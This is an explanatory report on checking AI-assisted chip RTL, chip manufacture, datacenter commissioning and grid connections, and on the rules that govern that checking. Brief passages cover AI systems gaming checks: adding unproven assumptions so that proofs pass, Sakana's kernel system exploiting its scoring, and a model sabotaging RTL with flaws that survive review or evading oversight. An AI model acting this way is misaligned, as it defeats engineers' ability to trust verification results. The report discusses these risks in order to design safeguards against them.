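Assumptions about inputs are easier to overlook. Suppose a circuit receives an 8-bit number, which can range from 0 to 255. An AI system finds that the input never exceeds 127, so the highest bit, which is worth 128, is always 0. It removes the wire and the storage for that bit. The equivalence checker first reports a counterexample with an input above 127, but the proof succeeds once someone adds the assumption that such inputs never occur.

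Dropping the first binary digit of each input is a good saving if no input exceeds 127. But if an input of 130 arrives, the chip turns it into 2 (10000010 loses its first digit) and carries on without an error message. A verifier therefore needs to know who established the limit of 127.

A proof about one circuit may assume that a number it receives never exceeds some limit. The assumption is best supported when engineers have proved that the block supplying the number can't produce anything larger. A written rule in the specification is weaker support, because that block may not follow it. Tests that never produced a larger number are weaker still, since they cover only a sample. In the worst case, the AI system added the assumption itself because the proof would not pass without it. The tool's report could look the same in all four cases, so a reviewer has to read the list of assumptions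 as well as the result.

A limit that holds when it is established can also stop holding later. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost about 40 seconds after launch because its guidance software converted a number to a 16-bit format that was too small to hold it. The software came from Ariane 4, whose flight path had kept the number within range. Chip companies routinely reuse blocks, and a block that is safe in one chip may receive a larger input in the next.

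Removing all assumptions isn't practical, because a checker will try inputs that never occur and report errors that don't matter. *Will AI mess my RTL?* (Homs, Palomar and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a circuit that tracks which instructions are still running. A correct requirement failed until the researchers added the assumption that a signal for cancelling instructions stayed off. Their software writes requirements automatically but leaves assumptions to engineers, because a premature assumption can make a faulty design pass.

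In the extreme case, assumptions contradict each other. If one file requires an input to be above 200 and another requires it to be below 100, no input satisfies both, and a checker can "prove" any requirement. Engineers call such a result vacuous. They can guard against it by having the tool produce an example of behaviour that the assumptions allow before they accept the proof.

### Rewriting a circuit and designing a new one

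All of this favours rewriting existing designs over creating new ones. When an AI system rewrites a block that already works, engineers can compare the new version with the old one, which serves as a golden reference, a design they trust to be correct. They could do this when OpenAI's models rewrote blocks for AMD.

*LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (2026) shows how a company could check design changes made by AI. Four AI agents take turns trying to save power by switching off the clock in idle parts of a circuit. Each edit must first pass a sequential equivalence check against the original design. The system then measures power and accepts the edit if power has fallen and the circuit is at most 10% larger than the original and still meets its timing target. If an agent gets nothing accepted in ten attempts, the system discards its changes.

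Checking a circuit's function before scoring its power protects against the sort of mistake that Sakana's kernel-writing system exploited, because an edit that changes the function never receives a score. Comparing every edit with the original circuit also prevents small deviations from building up over a long series of changes.

A new design has no known correct version to check it against. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AssertLLM2*, criticise earlier tests of AI verification tools for supplying one, since engineers verify a design because they don't yet know whether it is correct. Engineers have to start from a specification, usually a document in ordinary language with tables and diagrams, and the designer is free to decide anything it leaves out.

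According to 凤凰网, OpenAI scored 9,881 runs on two open-source processor cores, and all five models scored higher when designing a core from a written specification than when improving the existing one. This does not mean that new design is easier, since, as OpenAI pointed out, a model starting from the specification could leave out performance counters or some extra instructions that a model improving the existing core had to keep. OpenAI wants future tests to set stricter functional requirements, limit area and check timing after layout.

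The same problem came up with Design Conductor, a system that directs language models through a chip project. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* reports that the system turned a 219-word specification into a processor layout without human help. Its developers found they had to write the specification very precisely. When they left out a target for clock cycles per instruction, the system sometimes produced a much slower processor that still met every stated requirement.

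The specification could be this short because it referred to the public RISC-V standard. The developers could also compare the processor's results with those of Spike, a RISC-V reference simulator written by other people. That is good independent evidence, but it comes from simulation, and nobody had manufactured the processor when TechSpot wrote about it. Designers of a new AI accelerator usually have neither a public standard nor an independently written reference simulator.

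A company can write its own reference for checking the design. *FormalRTL* (2026) uses an ordinary software program that computes the right answers as the specification, and a formal tool checks that the AI-written RTL behaves the same way. If the check fails, the AI agents use the counterexample to correct the RTL. The method produced verified designs of more than 1,000 lines, although they were typically less efficient than engineers' own versions. A program is easier to run and review than RTL, and it leaves less room for interpretation than a prose specification. But the circuit is checked only against that program, so the check provides little independent assurance if the same AI system writes both.

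### Requirements written by AI

Property checking requires someone to turn the specification into assertions, which are precise statements that a simulator or proof tool can test. For the buffer, one assertion might be that the "full" signal is on whenever it holds 16 entries. Writing assertions is slow, specialised work, so researchers have tried to automate it.

Homs and colleagues built a system that reads an existing circuit and writes assertions about what it does. A proof tool tests each assertion, and the language model gets up to five attempts to repair those that fail. The proven assertions record how the circuit behaves, and engineers can test them again after every change. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, the system wrote 671 assertions for 14 circuits. The tool could prove about 51% of them at first and 70% after repairs. A failure could mean that the assertion was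 wrong or that it needed an assumption about the inputs.

The pass rate is a poor guide to how much of a design the assertions cover. For a circuit that counts the ones in a number, only 3 of 59 assertions passed, but those three dealt with the circuit's single output and covered 93.9% of the design. For a circuit that handles branch instructions, 12 of 14 passed but covered only 42%.

The snapshot caught a real AI error. The researchers asked a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to reorganise a circuit that decides which of two memory-lookup units gets served. The new version no longer let a request straight through when the circuit was idle, as it should have, and an assertion that had held for the original failed. A full equivalence check would have caught this too. Assertions are more useful when engineers intend to change part of a circuit's function, because an equivalence check will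 then always fail, while the assertions show which behaviour has survived. A snapshot costs €0.50 on average, so a company could afford to take one before every AI edit.

The method assumes that the original circuit is correct. If it read the faulty buffer, it could write an assertion that the "full" signal comes on at the seventeenth entry. If it wrote the correct assertion first, the proof tool would reject that assertion, and the repair step might change it to match the fault. Zheng and colleagues see this risk in every method that derives assertions from finished RTL. Assertions that come only from the specification are more independent, but they are harder for an AI system to connect to the right signals and clock cycles.

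A proven assertion can also be useless, because it may hold for faulty designs too. "The 'full' signal is always either 0 or 1" is true of both the correct buffer and the faulty one. Wu and colleagues therefore judge assertions partly by whether they detect planted errors. Their benchmark has 83 designs, each with 20 faulty versions containing one error apiece. A good assertion should hold for the correct design and fail for at least one of the faulty versions. This is a much better test than the share of assertions that pass, provided the planted errors resemble those that designers, including AI designers, make.

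*Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (Aditi, 2026) tests for a different weakness, sensitivity to how a design is worded. The study rewords 40 short programs without changing their behaviour, by renaming signals, swapping the order of terms or adding unnecessary brackets, and has two small open models write assertions for each version. Aditi concludes that accuracy on one wording does not establish that a model is reliable. A company could run the same test on its own design files and have an engineer investigate any disagreement between the assertions.

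The following results cover other verification tasks, and most come from the survey by Zheng and colleagues. The last column matters as much as the scores.

| Task for the AI system | Result | What decided whether it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a circuit after a failed proof | 71.1% on the first attempt, 86.8% within five | The checks supplied with 38 test cases |
| Correct a faulty assertion | 73.7% to 83.8%, depending on the design | Proof against a circuit that the researchers assumed to be correct |
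| Write and debug circuits from descriptions | 100% on one benchmark, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The benchmark's own tests |
| Report security flaws in a chip | Of 51 reports, 19 were vulnerabilities, 14 were warnings and 18 were false | The researchers' classification |
| Judge whether two circuits are equivalent | 68.1% correct | A conventional equivalence checker |

The 100% score shows that the circuits passed the supplied tests, but not that they met the whole specification. The model in the last row predicts the answer instead of proving it, and it is wrong nearly a third of the time, which is too often for a final check. That experiment comes from *DeepRTL2* (2025), which used a conventional checker to decide which of GPT-4o's rewrites had kept the original function, and trained its model on the results.

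Many of these figures come from models that are now well behind the best, and some kinds of error have nearly disappeared. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), which covers software rather than chips, found syntax errors in 27% of GPT-4's attempts and 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Tools catch syntax errors immediately, but an assertion that is valid, provable and too weak is much harder to notice. The paper notes that its automatic sorting of errors may have undercounted incomplete specifications. As models improve, reviewers will therefore see fewer mistakes that tools can detect, and a larger share of the remaining mistakes will be about what the assertion should have required.

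### Proofs that others can check

A checker may contain errors, or someone may have tampered with it. If it reports a counterexample, an engineer can easily confirm it by feeding that input to both circuits in an ordinary simulator and seeing whether the outputs differ. A report that no such input exists is harder to confirm, because the checker may have ruled out a vast number of cases.

Many solvers can therefore write a certificate, a record of the proof's steps for a separate program to check. The checking program can be far smaller than the solver because it doesn't have to search for a proof, so people can examine its code much more closely. For the buffer, the certificate could be the statement that it never holds more than 16 entries. Finding such a statement for a complicated circuit may take hours, but the checking program only has to confirm that the statement is true at the start,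 that no clock cycle can make it false, and that it rules out the error.

This suits AI systems well. Zheng and colleagues describe several projects in which a language model proposes inductive invariants and a conventional tool tests them. In one, the tool returns the step at which a proof failed, such as the one from 19 entries to 20, and the model proposes a stronger invariant. The method has helped verify several RISC-V processors. A false invariant won't pass, however the model arrived at it and even if the model had some other aim.

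An AI system can even improve the checker under this arrangement, though letting it edit the software that checks its work would be reckless without certificates. In the IC3-Evolve project, a language model rewrites the search rules of a property checker to make it faster. The researchers accept a change only if the new version supports each "safe" result with a certificate that other software can verify, and each "unsafe" result with a counterexample that they can replay. The finished checker runs without the language model.

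Like the proof behind it, a certificate doesn't show that the requirement was right or that inputs stay below 128. It may also leave out the step in which a tool translated the RTL into a formula for the solver, so the certificate could be valid even if the translation was wrong. Checking the same RTL with another vendor's tool helps catch such mistakes. Outsiders have fewer options, because *FormalRTL* found few actively maintained open-source tools for comparing software references with RTL.

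### Who writes the checks

Tools can't resolve ambiguity in a specification, which is one reason chip companies have separate verification teams. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 industry survey in which custom-chip projects averaged more than 14 verification engineers at their peak, compared with about 12 designers. The division between designers and verifiers has never been complete, since the designers also spent about half their time on verification.

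Suppose the specification says that the buffer must signal "when no further entry is possible". A designer might make it signal when it rejects the seventeenth entry, while a verification engineer might expect the signal when the sixteenth entry fills the last place. The engineer's test then fails, so they ask the architect which reading is right. If one AI model does both jobs, it can use the same reading in the design and the test, a common-cause failure of the kind described earlier, so the test passes and nobody asks the architect.

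A company can keep some of this independence even if agents do most of the work. Zheng and colleagues recommend judging a repaired design with tests or proofs that the AI system could not use while making the repair. They also advise that a system should not respond to a failure by changing the standard for accepting its own work. For the circuit with the missing bit, the agent could propose the limit of 127, but someone responsible for the neighbouring block would have to confirm it.

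The verification team also needs a rule for proofs that don't finish. When a tool runs out of time or memory, it has found neither a proof nor an error, so a report that lists only failures will omit the unfinished proof. This is most likely to happen with large multipliers and extensively reorganised circuits, where AI systems are now finding some of their best savings. The team can split the proof into smaller parts, test the affected block more heavily in simulation, or reject the rewrite and keep the old circuit, losing only the expected saving.

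## Can finished chips and built sites be checked against their designs?

Engineers can compare a finished chip or a new datacenter with its design. A match shows that the factory or builder followed the plans, but not that the plans were sound. Suppose an AI system designed the faulty buffer that signals "full" at the seventeenth entry, and nobody noticed before sign-off. The factory would reproduce the fault in every chip, and even a perfect inspection would find no difference from the design.

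*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), a study of chip imaging, explicitly assumes that someone tampered with the chip at the factory or in transit and that every earlier step was clean. People overseeing an AI designer worry mostly about those earlier steps, but they still need physical checks to confirm that the chip in the rack matches the verified design file. AI systems also work in chip factories, where they could cause errors after the design is signed off.

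| Method | What engineers compare the chip with | Cost and coverage | Does it destroy the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory test | Responses that software calculated from the netlist | Usually seconds or minutes per chip; covers every chip, and most possible defects | No |
| Power, timing and emission measurements | A trusted chip or a model of one | Fast once set up; covers the chip's overall behaviour | No |
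| Electron microscopy | The layout file | Roughly 12 to 50 hours per square millimetre in the 2023 study; covers one chip at a time | Yes |
| X-ray imaging | The layout file | Hours for a region a few micrometres across | Often, because many instruments need a small piece cut from the chip |

### Tests at the factory

Manufacturers test each chip on the wafer and again after packaging. Designers include extra circuitry that lets a test machine load chosen values into the chip's registers, run the clock briefly and read the results. Software computes the inputs and the expected outputs from the netlist. To check whether the output of an AND gate is stuck at 0, for example, the machine sets both inputs to 1 and reads the output, which should be 1.

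The faulty buffer would pass, because the netlist predicts a signal at the seventeenth entry and the chip gives one. These tests look for manufacturing defects, and they don't catch all of those either. A formula that Williams and Brown published in 1981 estimates how many get through:

share of shipped chips with a defect = 1 − Y^(1 − T)

If the yield (the share of manufactured chips that have no defect) is 50% and the tests detect 99% of possible faults, about 0.7% of shipped chips are defective. In a cluster of 16,384 accelerators, that would be about 113 chips. Detecting 99.9% of faults would cut the number to about 11. Some of these undetected defects later cause silent data corruption.

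Good chips of the same design are not identical either. Nvidia's full Hopper design has 144 processor blocks, but the best-known version of the H100 uses only 132, so Nvidia can sell chips in which a few blocks don't work. Anyone comparing two H100s has to allow for differences in which blocks are used.

### Measuring power, timing and emissions

Engineers can also measure how much power a chip draws, how quickly signals cross it and what electromagnetic radiation it emits. These measurements leave the chip unharmed, so a buyer could in principle make them on every chip. University of Florida's *Hardware Trojan Detection and Prevention* explains that researchers compare a chip's power use and signal delay with those of a "golden" chip or model. The Florida group has built a public collection of circuits containing known trojans, so that researchers can test detection methods on the same examples.

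A golden chip is hard to obtain because the surest way to confirm that a chip matches its layout is to take it apart, which destroys it. In 2007 Agrawal and colleagues proposed measuring a few randomly chosen chips and then dismantling them. If those chips match the layout, engineers can use their measurements as a reference for testing the rest. This method destroys only a few chips, but it requires the layout file, which most buyers don't have.

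More buyers are now in that position. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, writes that Google has nearly 100 TPU customers and lets them install TPUs in their own datacenters. Researchers are working on checks that need less from the manufacturer. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) deals with electromagnetic checks that use no golden reference, and *COVERT* (2026) deals with off-the-shelf hardware. But any method that learns what is normal from the chips it is checking will have trouble detecting a design fault that they all share.

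### Photographing a chip's layers

Puschner's team had the design files for four chips that one of its members, Thorben Moos, had designed and sent for manufacture. The researchers couldn't alter the finished chips, so Moos made ten small changes to each chip's design files. Other members then had to find the differences without knowing where they were.

The researchers removed silicon from the back of each chip until they reached the layer containing the logic cells, which destroyed the chip. They then photographed this layer in small tiles with a scanning electron microscope. The 65 nm chip alone took 4,225 images, according to HGI's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. Software lined the images up with the design file and compared them cell by cell.

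| Manufacturing technology | Cells in the chip | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, or 92.5%. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip, the closest of the four to current technology. Because that chip had only ten changes, the true detection rate for it could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. There were also 517 false alarms, one for every 6,600 cells, which is few enough for people to examine each one. Dust or debris caused 161 of them. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the researchers expect better results from a clean room and from microscopes designed for chips. They published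 their images and software so that others could improve the method.

Leading AI chips are much larger and denser than the 28 nm chip. An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, while the imaged part of the 28 nm chip was just under one. At the same speed, one microscope would take about three and a half years to image an H100, and the H100's smaller features would require more detailed images. Forty microscopes would take about a month, and a large AI developer could afford to use that many for one chip. False alarms could be the bigger problem, because a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000 at the 28 nm chip's rate.

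X-rays can show a chip's layers without anyone having to remove them one by one. In 2024 a Swiss-led team produced three-dimensional images of part of a commercial chip at 4 nm resolution. But the researchers had to cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres across, according to Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. A related method works on flat samples and resolved 18.9 nm in a chip made with 16 nm technology. Argyriou (2026), in *Neutron and photon science facilities at a crossroads*, expects such imaging to help verify chips made overseas. Argyriou directs one of the synchrotrons (large X-ray facilities) that would do this work, and is arguing for their funding. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, who set the 4 nm record, acknowledge in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that high-resolution X-ray methods are too slow for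 large-scale chip inspection.

Smaller instruments would let a company do the work in its own laboratory. Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues (2024) describe one in *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits Using a Scanning Electron Microscope*. It resolves features of 160 nm and keeps a flat sample in one piece, whereas most laboratory tools destroy everything outside a tiny chosen region. However, the sample had to be thinned and coated with platinum, so it was unlikely to be usable in a computer afterwards. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports that a new detector cut the time needed to image about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip from around 240 hours to just over 10, and that two hours might have been enough. If the circuit layers are 3.5 micrometres thick, as in Nakamura's sample, imaging one square millimetre would still take more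 than three years at the 10-hour speed, or about eight months at the two-hour speed.

None of these imaging studies covered a whole leading-edge AI accelerator. Google's eighth-generation TPUs apparently use 2 nm technology, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. The "2 nm" label no longer refers to a physical measurement, but it indicates that the circuits are several generations denser than anything in the 2023 study. Manufacturers may have done better privately, since they examine their own chips when something fails.

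### What US defence programmes achieved

The US Department of Defense has worried about untrustworthy chips for more than 20 years. It set up the Trusted Foundry Program with the National Security Agency in 2004 and later signed a ten-year contract with IBM, according to Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). Under the programme, approved suppliers with security-cleared staff handle sensitive designs. In *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*, Coleman (2023) reports that 27 experts reviewed the programme and found that it mainly keeps designs secret. It relies on good commercial practice to protect chips from alteration, without verifying that it does.

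The programme has also fallen behind the technology. In 2023 its most advanced accredited process was 12 nm, and the department had no plan to accredit anything newer. The National Academies noted in 2024 that the department can't maintain its own leading-edge factories and has to rely on commercial ones. AI developers rely on the same kind of factories.

DARPA, the department's research agency, tried to replace trust in suppliers with measurement. Its TRUST programme aimed to detect any change to a chip, whether or not it was malicious (DARPA, *TRUST*). *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* (Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale, 2008) lists the targets for the first phase. Teams had 480 hours to examine 100,000 transistors, with at most one false alarm per 1,000. They had to detect 90% of altered transistors if an untrusted factory had made the chip, but only 80% if the custom design came from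 an untrusted source. AMD's MI455X has 320 billion transistors, so at that maximum rate there would be 320 million false alarms.

The target for design is lower because designs are harder to check. Collins (2008) notes in *Trust in Integrated Circuits* that commercial design tools check whether a chip has every function in its specification, but generally not whether someone has added others. Wilt and colleagues point out that a comparison needs a trusted version of the design to compare against. An equivalence check of rewritten RTL uses the original code, but a new chip may have only a written specification. They also argue that a supplier's good record cannot establish trust in its next design, because an adversary may choose when to act. The same would be true of an AI system that had behaved well on earlier projects.

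Few results are public. DARPA's summary of TRUST describes the programme's aims and methods but gives no final detection rates. DARPA's *IRIS* reports no results from the completed programme of the same name, which aimed to work out a chip's function without destroying it. ISI's *A sampling of current and former R&D projects and federal agency sponsors* lists other projects that tried X-ray inspection and split manufacturing. In split manufacturing, an advanced factory makes the transistors and a trusted one adds the upper wiring, so the advanced factory never receives the whole design.

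A later programme, SSITH, produced a clearer result on a different problem, designing processors that resist common attacks on hardware weaknesses. IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks* reports that 580 researchers invited to attack these processors found ten vulnerabilities in 13,000 hours. The exercise is good evidence about defences against hackers, but it did not test whether anyone could detect a change to the chip itself.

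The department's newer approach, called quantifiable assurance, uses data that commercial companies already collect at each step of design and manufacture. In a pilot, two design teams took three chips to tape-out, using two foundries. The extra checks turned up inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities, which suggests that the data are worth examining. But companies were reluctant to share proprietary information, and Coleman's panel rejected the programme's name, arguing that "assurance cannot be measured or quantified" and that experts can only weigh the evidence.

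The panel also concluded that design, verification, packaging and testing carry the highest risk of tampering, and that making masks and wafers at a leading-edge factory carries the lowest. Past efforts had concentrated on the factory. The panel's ranking is expert judgement about military chips, but it suggests that an AI developer with a limited budget should spend more on checking the design than on imaging the finished chip.

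### Identity, attestation and supply records

Imaging one chip supports conclusions about others made from the same masks, but a buyer still needs to know that the chips in its servers came from those masks. A hardware root of trust, a small protected part of the chip that holds a secret key, can help. Synopsys' *Securing Chipset Design in DARPA's AISS Program* describes using one to give each device a permanent cryptographic identity.

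The key also makes attestation possible, in which a chip provides signed evidence of what software it is running:

1. The buyer's computer sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
2. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of the firmware it has loaded.
3. It signs the fingerprint and the random number with its secret key.
4. The buyer's computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the fingerprint against a list of approved versions.

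If all this succeeds, the buyer has good evidence that a chip with a genuine key is running approved firmware. The buyer can't tell from the signature whether the firmware is any good or the arithmetic circuits are correct, so the accelerator with the faulty buffer would give a valid answer every time. The evidence also depends on the key staying secret and on the root of trust working properly, and AI systems may have helped design the root of trust too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers using such features to check how countries use AI chips. It lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems and warns that insecure chips might need replacing.

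Supply records can show which factory made a batch of chips, who packaged it and who handled it in transit, so a buyer can trace related chips when one turns out to be faulty. But these records contain only what somebody entered, and few buyers can see their whole supply chain. GAO (2025), the US government's auditor, found that the Department of Defense's efforts gave it little insight into the vast majority of its more than 200,000 suppliers. Even a complete shipping history wouldn't show which parts of the design an AI system wrote, unless the design company kept that information and passed it on.

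### Commissioning a datacenter

Datacenter engineers have an advantage over chip engineers because they can test a site against what it needs to do as well as against its drawings. For example, server makers specify a safe temperature range. If a site exceeds that range at full load, it has a fault, whether the builder departed from the design or the design itself was bad.

Commissioning usually has five levels. Engineers test major equipment at the supplier's factory, inspect it after delivery and installation, start it up, test each system separately, and finally test all the systems together.

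A cooling loop shows how a test can expose a design error. The water's temperature rise depends on the heat it absorbs and how fast it flows:

temperature rise = heat ÷ (flow × heat capacity of water)

Removing 1 MW of heat with water that warms by 10 °C takes about 24 litres a second. Suppose an AI planning tool chose pipes that carry only 16. If the builder installed them as drawn, they would pass an inspection against the drawings. Engineers would find the mistake when they switched on 1 MW of heaters and measured the water warming by 15 °C instead of 10.

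A test with heaters covers only the conditions on the day. A site that copes with full load in mild weather may struggle in a heatwave, so engineers have to calculate its summer performance or test it again in summer. Heaters also draw steady power, while thousands of accelerators working on one model can start and stop together, making power demand swing. Meta reported in its Llama 3 paper that these swings could reach tens of megawatts across a datacenter. Trial runs on real servers are a better way to test whether a site can handle them.

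Where an AI system controls the cooling, the commissioning team can directly test the limits placed on it. Engineers can send the local controller an instruction outside the permitted range and confirm that the controller rejects it, then disconnect the AI system and check that the conventional rules take over. Neither test requires them to understand why the AI system chooses its settings.

### Checking a grid connection

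An independent power-flow study can catch errors in a grid plan. A second team repeats the planners' calculation, preferably with different software and, just as important, with data it has obtained separately.

Suppose a new datacenter will draw 600 MW through two parallel lines. Power divides between them in inverse proportion to their impedance, which is roughly how strongly each line opposes the flow. Line A has half the impedance of line B, so A will carry 400 MW and B will carry 200 MW. A can safely carry only 350 MW. But the planning file lists the two impedances as equal, so the study predicts 300 MW on each line and the planners approve the connection. A second team using the same file will also get 300 MW, even with different software. A team that takes the impedances from the utility's measurements will find the overload.

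If nobody finds the mistake on paper, engineers can still catch it during staged energization. They first connect the substation equipment without load and check its voltages and protection. The datacenter then adds load in steps. At 150 MW, line A should carry 75 MW according to the plan, but the meter reads 100 MW. Nothing has overloaded yet, so the engineers can stop, correct the file and decide whether to strengthen the line or limit the datacenter's demand.

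The last defence is the protective relay, which measures the current, and often the voltage, at its own place on the grid and opens a circuit breaker if either goes outside set limits. For a severe fault, this can take less than a tenth of a second. The relay doesn't use the planning software's predictions, so errors in them don't affect its measurements. But an engineer has to choose its limits, and if the engineer copies line A's limit from a file that wrongly gives 500 MW, the relay will let the line overheat. A utility is therefore better protected if a separate team sets the relays from the equipment's own ratings and tests them by injecting known currents.

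Relays protect equipment rather than the supply, so if line A disconnected at full load, all 600 MW would shift to line B, which might then disconnect too. Protection systems at many separate sites can also cause a problem for the grid when they act at once. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused repeated dips in voltage, and about 60 datacenters switched to backup power at almost the same time. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, the voltage rose, and operators had to act to bring it back down. A commissioning test at any one of those sites could have confirmed that its backup power worked and still not revealed the combined effect.

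### Finding and repairing errors

| Where the error is | How people are likely to find it | How they can repair it | What it affects meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Wrong results, if someone compares them with an independent source | Firmware or software workaround if possible; otherwise new masks, new chips and months of waiting | Every copy of the chip, and the work done on it |
| Cooling settings | Temperature and energy readings, often within minutes or hours | Restore the old settings in minutes | Usually one site |
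| Cooling equipment | Full-load tests, or the first hot summer | Add or replace pipes and machines, often over weeks or months | Usually one site |
| Grid connection | An independent study, meter readings during energization, or a relay that trips | Cut demand at once; a new line or transformer can take years | The datacenter and possibly its neighbours |

Chip errors are harder to find after installation than power or datacenter errors, because an incorrect result doesn't overheat equipment or trip a breaker. Grid errors can take as long as chip errors to repair permanently, but the utility can reduce the load in the meantime. A company can also stop using a faulty chip function, but it may lose much of the performance it paid for.

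Replacing a whole stock of chips would take longer still. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years, and that manufacturing more secure chips and replacing most of the existing stock would take two to five years. These estimates are for security features, but a company that had to replace faulty accelerators would face the same queues for design work and factory capacity.

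Chip buyers could adopt a form of staged energization. A company could install the first few hundred accelerators of a new design, run the same calculations on them and on chips of an older, unrelated design, and install the rest only if the results agree. This would catch some errors while they affected only a few racks. The benefit would be smaller if the factory were already making the rest of the order, so the company would need to plan for the delay before buying the chips.

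## Who must check this work, and what do companies disclose?

Companies decide for themselves how to check most AI-assisted chip design. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law on frontier AI models requires a company to tell anyone that an AI system rewrote its RTL code. American grid planners, however, must study the effect of a large new connection whatever software they use, and regulators can fine them if they don't. AI developers have made voluntary promises about their most capable models, but these promises cover AI research far more thoroughly than engineering.

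### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, covers AI systems used as safety components in running critical infrastructure, including electricity supply and datacenters. The supplier of such a system must manage its risks, build in logging and design it so that people can oversee it. The supplier assesses its own compliance and registers the system with national authorities rather than in the EU's public database. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so they may not apply yet.

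The Act's preamble defines a "safety component" narrowly, as something that protects people or the infrastructure but isn't needed for the infrastructure to work. One example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Google's cooling software would probably fall outside the definition, because it exists to save energy and a separate local controller enforces the operating limits. An agent that edits RTL probably would too, because it doesn't run any infrastructure.

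Another part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models. It has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. But the preamble exempts a model that its developer uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that designing a chip for 2028 is not essential to anything it sells today, while a regulator might reply that the chip will soon run the company's main service. The exemption matters most for unreleased models, which the developer's chip team may be among the first to use, because the duties apply anyway to a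 model that is already on sale.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, directly covers internal use. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public has no right to see these summaries, and the law doesn't require an outside audit.

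Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. If a design fault ruined 50,000 accelerators worth $25,000 each, the loss would be $1.25 billion, but it would not count if the AI that designed them had simply made an error. Sabotage might count if the model had evaded control to commit it.

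The law's compute threshold is also ten times as high as the EU's. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would use five times the EU's threshold but half of California's. AMD, Broadcom and Synopsys are not in the business of training models this large, so SB 53 is unlikely to cover their use of AI in their own design work.

Outsiders also can't easily tell who does the assessments. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI found no publicly named person or team responsible for the assessments or the quarterly summaries, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for both laws, names the subsidiary responsible in the United States, but not the people who do the work. The framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight.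 One of its risk tiers describes a model that can insert subtle flaws that survive expert review. This would fit a model that sabotages RTL well, but the examples are about software, and the framework doesn't mention chip design.

US grid rules apply to engineering work whether a person or an AI does it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, which become binding when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. One standard, FAC-002, requires planners to study how a new power plant, line or large customer would affect the grid. Another, TPL-001, requires them to test their plans every year against a range of possible failures, share the results with neighbouring planners and answer written comments within 90 days. Auditors check the records, and a violation can bring a fine of more than $1 million a day.

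A planner who used a language model for part of a study would remain responsible for all of it. But these standards don't require planners to record which parts an AI system did, or to repeat the calculation with other software. They also mostly bind utilities and grid operators, so a datacenter's own control software is subject mainly to the conditions the utility sets in the connection agreement.

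Guidance on AI in grid operations is voluntary. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies abroad published principles for using AI in systems that control physical equipment. The agencies recommend that people stay responsible for safety decisions and that operators be able to fall back on conventional control if the AI fails. NERC's September 2025 alert on large loads also consists of recommendations.

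| Binding rule | Does it cover AI that designs or runs infrastructure? | Who checks? | Who sees the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, critical infrastructure | Only safety components in live operation | The supplier of the system | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Only through duties on the model; purely internal use may be exempt | The developer, under the Commission's supervision | Mainly the Commission |
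| California's SB 53 | Internal use, but only for listed catastrophic risks | The developer | The public sees the framework; the state sees the summaries |
| US grid reliability standards | Grid studies and operation, with or without AI | Planners and operators, then auditors | Neighbouring planners, auditors and regulators |

### What AI developers promise

SB 53 requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes under that law, so the promises in that framework are binding. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a legal compliance document separate from their broader safety policies, which remain mostly voluntary.

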